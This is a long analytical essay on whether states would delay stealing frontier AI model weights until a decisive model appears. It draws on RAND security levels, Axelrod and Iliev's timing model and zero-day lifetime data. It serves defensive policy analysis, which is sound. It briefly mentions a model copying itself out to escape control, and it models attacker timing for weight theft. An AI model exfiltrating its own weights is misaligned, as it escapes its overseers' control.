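# Whether states can wait to steal the decisive AI model

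## The argument that a state can wait to steal

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A few American companies hold the weights of most frontier models, the most capable of their day, and rival states have reasons to want them. A common argument for guarding these weights is that it delays theft. Even if a determined state eventually gets in, it has to do without the model until then. The objection is that a capable state may have no need to steal early. It can prepare the theft in advance, leave ordinary models alone, and take the one that matters most.

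### What a thief gets, and what it still lacks

A model's weights are stored in a file. Helen Toner (2026), who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a leading model's file runs to several terabytes, which makes copying it out awkward but possible. A thief who succeeds gets what took a world-class team months of work and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and can modify it at will.

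A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, lists two requirements. The thief needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which might be inferred from the weights, and computing power for inference (running the model rather than training it). The study priced inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

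A hacking team needs few chips to run one copy of a stolen model, but a state that wants thousands of copies working as researchers needs a great many. Pukar Hamal, head of the firm SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks both the leading chips and the data for competitive frontier AI.

The thief also lacks the people and methods that made the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that stolen weights give immediate use of one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, so when the developer moves on to the next generation, the thief has to steal again or catch up through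 its own work.

Why, then, would a state bother? Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he describes as hastily written, begins with two reasons not to. Selling public access to a stolen model would lose money, because the thief could not match the developer's chips and scale, and weights alone teach little about how to build the next model. He then lists what a thief might want:

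- to train away the safeguards and use the model for surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism;
- to sell the weights to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, though he doubts the price would hold if freely downloadable models trail by only a couple of months;
- to use a model that its developer has not yet released;
- to publish the weights out of conviction, which he thinks unlikely for a state because of the diplomatic cost.

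His list also includes a model that copies itself out to escape control, which is no state's motive.

The unreleased model is the item worth waiting to steal. Banerjee imagines OpenAI internally using a future system that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that copied it could speed up its own research and perhaps leap ahead. A state that wants to overtake its rival this way wants the first model that is good enough at research, and an earlier model would be a poor substitute. Waiting makes less sense for a state that wants help with surveillance, because any good model will do and it benefits from having one sooner.

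Andrew Lohn's testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), described a more immediate reason to steal. China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, he said, but were growing because leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, above all in hacking. His example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that outsiders could not freely try, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Yet Lohn also warned against assuming that China shares American ambitions. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while China is racing to spread cheap models that are good enough. A government with that aim may never single out one model as the one to steal.

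### Whether a state could do it now

RAND's study grades how well a developer protects its model weights on five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should withstand. The figures below for people, time and money are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
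| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

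At the top two levels, attackers also have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year but only a handful of SL5 operations, so they have some reason to save their best effort for a target valuable enough to justify it. But an operation that takes years cannot wait to start until a remarkable model appears, so a state has to commit people and money before it knows what it will steal.

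In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The leading developers are some way below that disputed range. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose summary appears in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity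 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, explains that the gap persists because closing it could slow the development of models. The companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can access.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reason to distrust the exact grade, but only a weak reason to think the company is safe from states, since Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated states. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the grade applies to the companies as a whole, so it doesn't show whether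 either one guards its best model more closely than the rest.

If the report is right, a leading state could probably take frontier weights today, but there is no public evidence that any state has. The thefts Toner listed in April 2026 involved other material. An intruder took technical secrets from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, the Google employee Linwei Ding took confidential files, many of them about AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. RAND counted one earlier case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked beyond recall, but those models came from Meta and Mistral, and no government is known to have stolen them. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that American agencies accused Chinese AI companies in September 2026 of distillation,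 which means training a model on another model's outputs without obtaining a copy of its weights.

The lack of evidence is little reassurance. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The government might not hear of an attempt either. In April 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) was still asking developers by letter whether they had any policy of notifying the government if one of their own models tried to send weights out. The public record therefore doesn't show whether a state is waiting, has tried and failed, has not cared enough to try, or already has a copy.

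### The case for delay

The best argument for delaying a thief starts from how quickly models age. Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones. Suppose a new American model has a six-month lead, and security measures force a thief to spend four months getting at it. The thief then gains two months before its own country's developers would have matched the model anyway. With two more months of delay, the theft would hardly be worth the trouble. On this view, the defences need to hold only for about as long as the model stays ahead.

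A developer can also use the time it gains to build better defences. RAND expected some SL5 measures to take years, and its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities in which trained models could run. A developer that holds thieves off while it builds such facilities may have them ready before its most important model exists. Each attempted theft also ties up skilled people the attacker could have used elsewhere and gives the defender another chance to catch the attacker.

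This assumes that the attacker starts work only when the model appears. A state that broke in a year earlier and has kept its access has already spent the four months, so it can copy the new model within a week of the model's appearance.

### The critique in five premises

Stated in full, the critique needs all of the following:

1. A state can hold its means of access, whether a foothold (hidden access to the developer's systems) or a stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker), until it wants to use them.
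2. Holding them is cheap.
3. A theft may reveal the access and so end it.
4. One model will matter far more than the rest.
5. The attacker will recognise that model in time to take it.

It follows that the state should wait, and that measures which only delay an early theft protect models it did not plan to steal. Several people have made parts of this argument. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House hearing that the United States could not safeguard its weights "if the CCP decides to steal them", according to the record published by the Select Committee Democrats. His wording suggests that Beijing would choose when to steal. But in written testimony, Mahmood described a campaign that was already escalating, driven by China's weakness in capital, talent and semiconductors, which seems less consistent with waiting.

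Past intrusions provide some evidence about whether access lasts. RAND reported that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery and that capable attackers often know of zero-days years before anyone reports them. But these findings concern intrusions in general. Access to an AI developer has to survive new data centres, new staff and a security team under pressure to improve, and a foothold in the office network may not lead to the weights. AI tools are also finding flaws in large numbers. Lohn spoke of a backlog of thousands at the AI companies, and some of those may be flaws that a state was saving. Other evidence on whether access lasts comes from measured lifetimes of secret flaws and from Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that kept hidden access to American infrastructure.

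A state that waits gives up the use of every model it declines to steal, and this loss is larger than what it spends on hacking. Holding access does seem cheap if one counts only the hackers' budget. RAND noted that states build tools for many operations, so each further use costs them far less than the tools did. Chinese companies have not held back from using American models' outputs to train their own, though this practice, called distillation, relies on ordinary access to the models and puts no hidden access at risk. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, China has to choose between a theft now and a better one later.

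The argument depends more than it seems to on the risk that a theft exposes the attacker's access. Without that risk, a state could steal each generation as it came instead of choosing one. RAND observed that using a widely applicable flaw in one operation puts its use in others at risk. Banerjee argued that AI developers would tighten security after a theft, so attackers might have only "one chance", but he also said he would not be surprised by "many chances because security is hard". If attackers do get many chances, a state that waits gives up years of stolen models for no benefit. Banerjee also noted that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model to identify a stolen copy that someone published or sold access to, though a state running its copy in private would avoid this. Whether waiting is the better choice depends on two probabilities from a mathematical model of cyber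 conflict: persistence, the chance that unused access still works next period, and stealth, the chance that access still works after use.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the idea that one model will be far ahead of the others, at least among publicly known models. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known vulnerabilities. It trailed both on a test of building working exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A state whose own companies come that close has little need to steal a model. The critique's defenders can reply that the decisive model will be the one that automates AI research, and that a small lead there could compound. The length of Claude Mythos Preview's lead and the evidence on automated research are both relevant to that reply.

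A powerful model is easy to recognize once it has been announced. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, singled out Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. By then Mythos had been public knowledge for months. A state waiting to steal has a harder task, because the most valuable theft in Banerjee's list is of a model still in internal use. The state must also judge that nothing much better will follow soon, since if it steals one generation early, it may have used up its access on the wrong model. Soviet intelligence faced a comparable problem with the atomic bomb project and solved it. AI developers may be making the problem easier by publishing in advance the capability thresholds at which they promise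 stronger safeguards.

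## A mathematical model of when to use hidden access

A patient attacker, meaning a state that waits for a better model to steal, faces a problem older than AI. A spy service that has cracked an enemy's code takes a risk every time it acts on a decoded message, because the enemy may realize the code has been broken and change it. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when a government should risk such a resource, which could also be a double agent or a new weapon, and when it should save it for a more important event.

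Much later, Axelrod adapted his answer to computer intrusion with Rumen Iliev, a colleague at the University of Michigan. *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) considers an attacker that has a way into a target's systems, whether through zero-days, an insider or a mixture. The model covers espionage as well as sabotage, so it can be applied to the theft of AI model weights.

### How the model works

The model divides time into periods of, say, a year. In each period the attacker knows the current stakes, s, which are what it would gain by using its access now. It doesn't know what the stakes will be in later periods, only how likely each level is. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, so they are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6.

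The attacker chooses a threshold, T, and uses its access only when the stakes reach T. With a threshold of 5 it acts on a roll of 5 or 6, and its average gain per use, G(T), is 5.5. A lower threshold means more frequent use and a smaller average gain. Three other numbers enter the calculation:

- Persistence, P, is the chance that unused access still works next period.
- Stealth, S, is the same chance for access that the attacker has used. It is normally lower than P, because use gives the defender something to notice.
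- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next period is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev take 0.9 as typical, so a dollar next year counts as 90 cents.

Let V be the total value of holding the access, including everything the attacker may gain from it in future, and let q stand for Pr(s ≥ T), the probability that the stakes reach the threshold. With probability q the attacker uses its access. It then gains G(T) and has a chance S of still holding something worth V next period, which adds wSV. With probability 1 − q it waits, gains nothing now, and has a chance P of still holding the access, which is worth wPV. Together these give:

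V = q[G(T) + wSV] + (1 − q)wPV

V appears on both sides because an attacker whose access survives faces the same problem again next period. Moving every V to the left gives V[1 − wP + qw(P − S)] = qG(T), and dividing through gives Axelrod and Iliev's formula:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

One entry in the paper's results has w = 0.9, P = 1.0, S = 0.5 and a threshold of 4. Half of all rolls reach 4, and the average of 4, 5 and 6 is 5, so the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The bottom is (1 − 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.325. Dividing gives 7.69, the highest value available to this attacker. A threshold of 3 would give 7.50 and a threshold of 5 would give 7.33, so missing the best threshold by one lowers the value only slightly. Waiting for a 6 lowers it much more, to 5.71.

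The same equation gives a rule for a single decision. Using the access now yields s + wSV, and waiting yields wPV. The attacker should therefore act when s is at least w(P − S)V, the expected future value it gives up by exposing its access. In the example, this threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or 3.46, so the attacker should act on a roll of 4 but not on a roll of 3.

### What makes waiting pay

Persistence and stealth both make access more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev first varied persistence while keeping stealth at half of persistence. Up to a persistence of 0.4, the attacker does best to act on any roll. Above that, the best threshold rises to 3 at a persistence of 0.8 and 4 at 1.0. When they instead fixed persistence at 0.8 and raised stealth, the best threshold fell from 3 to 1, because an attacker that expects to be able to use its access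 again has little reason to save it.

None of these attackers is very patient. Even with a persistence of 0.9, an attacker facing an ordinary die acts on four rolls out of six. Attackers are very patient only when the stakes are far more uneven, as Axelrod and Iliev thought they were in international affairs. They suggested a die with faces of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and reported that more skewed stakes raise the best threshold. They printed no values for this die, but their formula gives the following values, again with w = 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence.

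| Attacker acts when stakes reach | Value with P = 0.9, S = 0.45 | Value with P = 0.5, S = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.7 | 9.1 |
| 16 | **24.6** | 12.8 |
| 8 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 21.7 | **14.3** |
| 2 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 17.6 | 13.5 |

If persistence, the chance that unused access survives a year, is 0.9, the best threshold is 16. If it is 0.5, the best threshold falls to 4. Neither attacker should wait for a 32, because it could lose its access before one appears and end up with nothing. This happens a third of the time when persistence is 0.9 and about 71% of the time when it is 0.5.

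Axelrod and Iliev concluded that low stealth, high persistence, and large stakes in rare events favour patience. These conditions correspond to three of the critique's premises, which are that a theft may expose the access, that unused access lasts, and that one AI model will matter far more than the rest. The mathematical model assumes the critique's other two premises. Holding access takes no resources, and the attacker always knows the current stakes, so it would always recognise the decisive AI model.

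Suppose that five faces of the die are ordinary models worth 1 each and the sixth is the decisive model. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.45, the attacker should ignore the ordinary models if the decisive one is worth more than about 3.8. With P = 0.5 and S = 0.25, that threshold rises to about 15.7. A state with durable access could therefore be right to wait for a model that is only a good deal better than the ordinary ones, while a state with fragile access would need to expect one worth far more.

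### When each generation is worth more than the last

A die describes AI progress poorly because a roll of 32 may be followed by a 1, whereas the next generation of a frontier model is usually better than the current one. Axelrod and Iliev mentioned that today's stakes might depend on yesterday's but did not explore the possibility. Axelrod had already noted in 1979 that a fixed threshold, the best policy in his model, might not be the best if stakes depend on earlier ones.

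A simpler calculation captures the upward trend. The two-period rule that follows is this reference's own and does not appear in Axelrod and Iliev's paper. Suppose that the current model is worth v to a thief and the next generation will be worth g times as much. A state that steals now gains v and has a chance S of being able to steal the next one too, for a total of v + wSgv. A state that waits gains wPgv. Waiting is better when:

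wg(P − S) > 1

The table applies this rule with w = 0.9 and a next generation worth three times the current one. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Persistence | Stealth | wg(P − S) | Better choice | Growth needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.89 | Wait | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.81 | Steal now | 3.7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | Steal now | 3.7 times |

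The rule assumes that a state that steals both models gets the full value of each. This may overstate or understate the value of stealing early. If the new model replaces the old one, the second theft adds only the improvement, so stealing early is worth less. In that case, the attacker with P = 0.9 and S = 0.6 should wait after all (2.43 against 2.08, in units of v), and the one with P = 0.5 is almost indifferent. But if a stolen model speeds up the thief's own research, it is worth more the earlier the thief has it, which favors stealing at once.

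The result also depends on stopping at two generations. If there is a third worth nine times the first, both of the attackers that should "steal now" do better to skip the first model, steal the second, and try for the third if their access survives. The two-period rule therefore understates the case for patience if growth continues. But if the value tripled forever, one more generation would always be worth waiting for, and the calculation would never give a date for the theft. It needs an end point, such as a decisive model after which further thefts no longer matter.

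The growth factor g deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a world in which developers stop increasing the computing power they use to train models and instead increase what they use to run them. A thief of weights then saves only the cost of training a similar model, which falls about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve, and must still pay the much larger cost of running the model. In that world g is below 1, so waiting is never worthwhile, however durable the access. But this argument values a stolen model at the cost of making another, which is reasonable if rivals could train one themselves but too low if they do not know how to reproduce its abilities.

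The case for waiting also weakens as a government becomes more impatient. A discount rate of 0.9 suits a government that cares almost as much about next year as about this one. A government that fears falling permanently behind, or expects a war soon, might have a rate closer to 0.5, which lowers the figure for the table's clearest case for waiting from 1.89 to 1.05.

Persistence also depends on the length of a period. Axelrod and Iliev measured it over about a year. If developers release a new generation every six months, access with a yearly persistence of 0.8 has a persistence of about 0.89 from one generation to the next. Frequent releases therefore make it less risky to wait for the next model, though each model is likely to improve less on the one before.

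An earlier model from the US Naval Postgraduate School, *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012), also has a prize that grows while the attacker waits. Two sides search for the same flaw. The side that finds it can improve its weapon before attacking, but the other side may find the flaw in the meantime. When the weapon's value grows steadily or levels off, the finder should wait as long as the next period's growth exceeds the chance of the rival's discovery multiplied by the harm the rival could then do. In one example, the weapon gains a point of value each period up to five, the rival has a 20% chance of discovery each period, and its attack would do one point of harm, so the finder should wait until the weapon reaches its full value.

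Schramm and colleagues nonetheless concluded that "success requires rapid action", based on a version of the game in which rules or bureaucracy stop one side from acting for a while after it finds the flaw. A state that chooses to wait because its prize is growing is in a different position. The game is also an imperfect model of theft, because a developer that finds the flaw can fix it and leave the thief with nothing, which is a heavier penalty than the one in the example.

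### Better detection encourages waiting, and eviction discourages it

Under the two-period rule, better defenses against theft can lead a state to wait for the next model, which is awkward for defenders. Stealth falls when a developer gets better at noticing thefts and shutting out the thief afterwards. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while persistence stays at 0.9, the result rises from 0.81 to 1.89, and a state that would have stolen the current model now waits.

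Eviction has the opposite effect. A developer that rebuilds its systems, replaces credentials and repairs flaws may remove an intruder that has not yet taken anything, which lowers persistence. With stealth at 0.2, lowering persistence from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the result from 1.89 to 0.81. In practice, a rebuild also removes access that the intruder has already used, so stealth falls too. Halving persistence from 0.9 to 0.45 and stealth from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.95, just low enough to make stealing now the better choice.

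Detection is still useful because it makes hidden access less valuable to the attacker. In Axelrod and Iliev's results, with persistence at 0.8, cutting stealth from 0.7 to 0.1 reduces the value of the access from 9.46 to 4.29, even after the attacker adjusts its timing. Detection protects ordinary models because stealing them is no longer worth the risk, but it protects the decisive model less because the attacker will accept exposure to get it. A developer that relies on good alarms and has seen no thefts may therefore be safe, or it may be the target of a state that is waiting. Axelrod and Iliev warned defenders against judging their own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low. In 1979, Axelrod had suggested that better technology for observing an opponent might even increase the potential for surprise.

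A state that expects to be evicted has a reason to steal today's model before it loses access. Eviction is still worthwhile for the defender if the decisive model is yet to come, but not if it already exists. Axelrod and Iliev made a similar point about the market for zero-days. The more effort people put into finding flaws, the more likely someone is to rediscover one that an attacker is saving, so persistence falls and the attacker uses the flaw sooner. Lohn told the congressional commission about a backlog of flaws found by AI tools, which should have the same effect once software makers fix them.

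### How the authors applied it to real cases

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Axelrod and Iliev judged its persistence low, because it depended on four zero-days, and its stealth fairly high, because it fed normal readings to the control room and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high, since delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favoured using it immediately, which is apparently what happened. The attackers gained perhaps six months. The code's escape also harmed them in a way they had probably not expected, because they had broken a precedent against industrial sabotage by computer.

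*New cyber-attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet* (Rathi, 2014) quotes the computer scientist Eerke Boiten, who called the model "far too simplistic" because it took no account of Stuxnet's need for four flaws at once. Axelrod and Iliev do allow for this in their estimate of persistence, but it deserves separate attention because access that depends on several flaws is much more fragile than any one of them. If each of four flaws independently has a 90% chance of lasting the year, the probability that all four last is only 0.66. At 80% each, it is 0.41. With stealth at 0.2 and a next generation worth three times as much, the two-period rule favours waiting at 0.66 (1.23) and stealing now at 0.41 (0.57). Stealing weights probably takes several steps too, so a state with one excellent zero-day may have less durable access than it appears to have.

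Routine Chinese espionage against American companies was harder to explain. The intrusions were often discovered and the stakes were not especially high, so China seemingly had reason to save its access for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev suggested that China may have expected its access to expire soon, or may have expected high stealth against some targets, since some victims took years to notice. Either expectation would justify frequent use.

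Their last case was a trade cutoff rather than a hack. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands, and China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which are essential to electronics and cars. At the time, China supplied 97% of world exports, and half of those went to Japan. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere in response, and China could not use the same threat again. Its hold over the market had been a resource with high persistence and very low stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have saved it for a more serious dispute.

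Rathi also quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who thought the model had merit because it fitted past cases well. That fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Axelrod and Iliev chose their descriptions of persistence, stealth and stakes after the events, and adjusting these three can make almost any date of attack look sensible. For example, they explained Iran's hasty, low-stealth attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco by supposing that Iran put a very high value on being seen to respond to Stuxnet.

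More important for the critique, none of the four cases shows a state waiting. In two, a state attacked promptly. In another, it used its access routinely, and in the last, it acted when waiting was the better choice under the mathematical model. This is partly a selection effect, because a state that is still holding its access leaves no incident to study. Even so, the closest parallel to weight theft is the espionage case, in which China stole early and repeatedly. The rare-earth case suggests that a government under political pressure may use up a valuable resource on a minor quarrel, even if a calculation favors saving it.

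### Whether anyone can measure the inputs

As a benchmark for stealth, Axelrod and Iliev noted that the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days. For persistence, they cited a finding that researchers independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of flaws in two popular browsers over three years, which would put persistence close to 1. Later studies have measured the lifetimes of secret flaws more directly. But these figures are for widely used software, not a foothold inside an AI developer.

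Stealth is harder to estimate for this kind of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no public data on how often a thief keeps its access afterwards. The stakes are even harder to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev said the field most needed a way to estimate the gains and losses from an attack, and they never put numbers on the variables in their four cases. Axelrod (2014), in *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, described the paper as an effort to begin to make "a small step".

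The objection rules out using the model to predict the date of a theft. It matters less for the comparisons, because the directions of the effects do not depend on exact values. An analyst also may not need to know persistence and stealth separately. With w = 0.9 and g = 3, only the gap between them matters, and waiting is better if one theft would cut the chance of keeping the access by more than about 37 percentage points. A security team could reasonably debate whether a theft would do that, though it would still have to guess g.

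Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, tried to repair the model. They complained that Axelrod and Iliev had left "stakes" too vague to be of use, since governments in a crisis treat everything as high stakes, and had ignored the losses that follow when a victim discovers an attack. The damage to relations with Germany over the alleged bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone was their example. They dropped the threshold and calculated the value of acting at a particular time, τ:

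V(τ) = (wP)^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t { E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ)) }, summed over all t after τ

The first term is the gain on the day of use, reduced by the discount rate and by the chance that the access has expired by then. The sum covers every later period. The attacker expects a further gain, G, while the intrusion stays secret and a loss, L (a negative number), once the victim has found it.

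Paulson and Griffin proved that if gains and losses are constant or shrink over time, the attacker should act at once or never. Any turning point in the value of attacking is a low point, so an intermediate date is never best. This result fits the theft of one particular model, whose value to a thief falls as other developers catch up, but not a choice between successive generations, where the gains rise.

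They also let the gains move up and down at random. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten periods each, with P = 0.8 and S = 0.2, the best time to act was usually the last period when the movements were small. When the movements were ten times as large, the best time was early, usually around the first step. However, Paulson and Griffin picked the best date in each run after seeing the whole run, which a real attacker could not do. Their version of the rare-earth case is the closest to AI, because they gave the gains an 80% chance of rising each period. Acting in the last period was best in about half of those runs. This gives some support for waiting when values trend upwards, but a state that always waited until the end would have chosen the wrong date about half the time.

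Their other cases show how much the results depend on the assumptions. For Stuxnet they set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, which implies that the worm was four times as likely to keep working if the attackers used it than if they left it alone. In the version of the Chinese espionage case with randomly moving gains, immediate use was almost never the best choice when the movements were small, and changing persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 made little difference. In the version with constant gains, immediate use was the best choice at every level of persistence. An analyst who wants to know whether a state will wait for a better AI model therefore has to settle how the value of models will change before trying to estimate persistence precisely. Paulson and Griffin suggested taking gains and losses from consensus estimates among decision-makers, but those decision-makers would have to estimate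 the value of an unreleased model without having seen it.

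## How long secretly held software flaws stay usable

Whether a state benefits from waiting depends heavily on persistence, the chance that unused access still works a year later. Researchers have measured persistence for access through zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. A state that finds a zero-day can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and keep it for later. The maker may ruin the exploit without learning that it existed, by finding the flaw, hearing about it from someone else, or rewriting that part of the program for other reasons.

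### How long exploits lasted in private hands

Governments do not publish their stockpiles of exploits. The nearest substitute is the records that a private exploit-development group, which RAND called BUSBY, shared with its researchers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND's Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016 and considered them fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

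For 127 of the exploits, RAND's researchers knew when the group had found the flaw and whether outsiders had since disclosed it. These exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, with a median of about five. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average is partly a projection, because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended and the researchers had to fit a curve to estimate how much longer they would last.

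Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that reliably predicted its lifetime. Differences between types of flaw, operating systems, and open and closed source code were not statistically significant, though the sample may have been too small to show any. A state can't tell in advance which flaws will last, so to maintain a reserve it has to keep several and expect to lose some.

Losses were heaviest in the first year, when outsiders disclosed 26 of the 127 exploits. RAND estimated that 79% of exploits survived one year, 71% survived two and 50% survived five. A new exploit thus had a persistence of about 0.79, while a year-old one had a persistence of about 0.9 (0.71 divided by 0.79). The difference could be due to chance. Ablon and Bogart thought their data fitted a constant risk, which implies a persistence of about 0.87 at any age.

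These figures overstate how long exploits stay usable, because they leave out 21 exploits that stopped working on current versions after the maker rewrote the code for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Several exploit developers told RAND that most of their exploits stopped working this way. If an AI developer updates its software promptly, exploits would stop working against it sooner than the 6.9-year average suggests.

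### Why another study found faster rediscovery

RAND also produced a figure that looks much better for hoarders. Ablon and Bogart assumed that an organisation removes dead exploits from its stock once a year, and calculated what share of the stock outsiders had discovered and disclosed since the last removal. The median was 5.76%. It was 0.87% with removals every 90 days and 40% with none in 14 years, so a rediscovery rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers.

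*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported higher numbers, based on public records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. The corrected share of flaws with at least two independent finders was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. The paper's first version put Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicate reports from Google's own automated testing as separate discoveries. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in that version.

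The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two finders, while RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled private team already knew about. Such a team may look in places that others don't, or use slow manual analysis where others rely on automated tests. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that second reports were less common for its most severe class of flaw (16.9%) than for the next two classes (28.1% and 25.8%), which suggests that flaws worth stockpiling are less likely to be found by someone else.

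The public records are also incomplete, because once a maker repairs a flaw, nobody has much reason to report it again. Herr and colleagues could count only second finders who came forward before the repair, so they thought their rates were probably too low.

Much of the gap disappears when only new flaws are compared. RAND's 5.76% covers a whole stockpile, including old flaws that have survived, flaws in abandoned software that nobody will ever repair, and some whose status RAND could not determine. RAND's survival table shows that outsiders had disclosed 21% of newly found exploits within a year, about the same as the Android figure. A persistence of 0.8 to 0.9 for a single flaw is therefore consistent with both studies. If an attacker needed only one flaw, that would be high enough to favour waiting in most of the earlier examples.

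### Attacks that need several flaws

Stealing model weights would probably require several flaws at once, as the Stuxnet attack did. The chance that four independent flaws all last two years is the chance that one flaw lasts a year, raised to the eighth power. In the last column of the table, the attacker has one spare flaw for each of the four steps, so a step fails only if both of its flaws stop working.

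| Chance that a flaw lasts one year | One flaw lasts two years | All four last two years | Attack still works with a spare for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 96% |
| 90% | 81% | 43% | 86% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 57% |
| 70% | 49% | 6% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | 4% |

At the two-year survival rate of 71% that RAND observed, an attack that needs four flaws has a 25% chance of still working after two years. Keeping a spare for each flaw raises that chance a great deal, but it doubles the number of flaws the state must find and keep secret. Spares help less if a single rewrite of one program would remove both a flaw and its spare.

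The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons are unusually short-lived for weapons. He says how long one lasts depends on the flaw, the access and the payload (the part that does the damage or the stealing), and also on who is attacking and who is defending. On this account, a weapon can fail while its flaw is still secret, for example because the target has moved to different machines. RAND's 6.9 years is therefore closer to an upper limit on a weapon's life than to an estimate of it.

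Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers, presumably because they can afford to keep replacing them. He also suggests that this short life may explain why states have used cyberweapons so much less than espionage tools. Stealing a model's weights is espionage, so his argument gives little reason to expect states to hold back from it.

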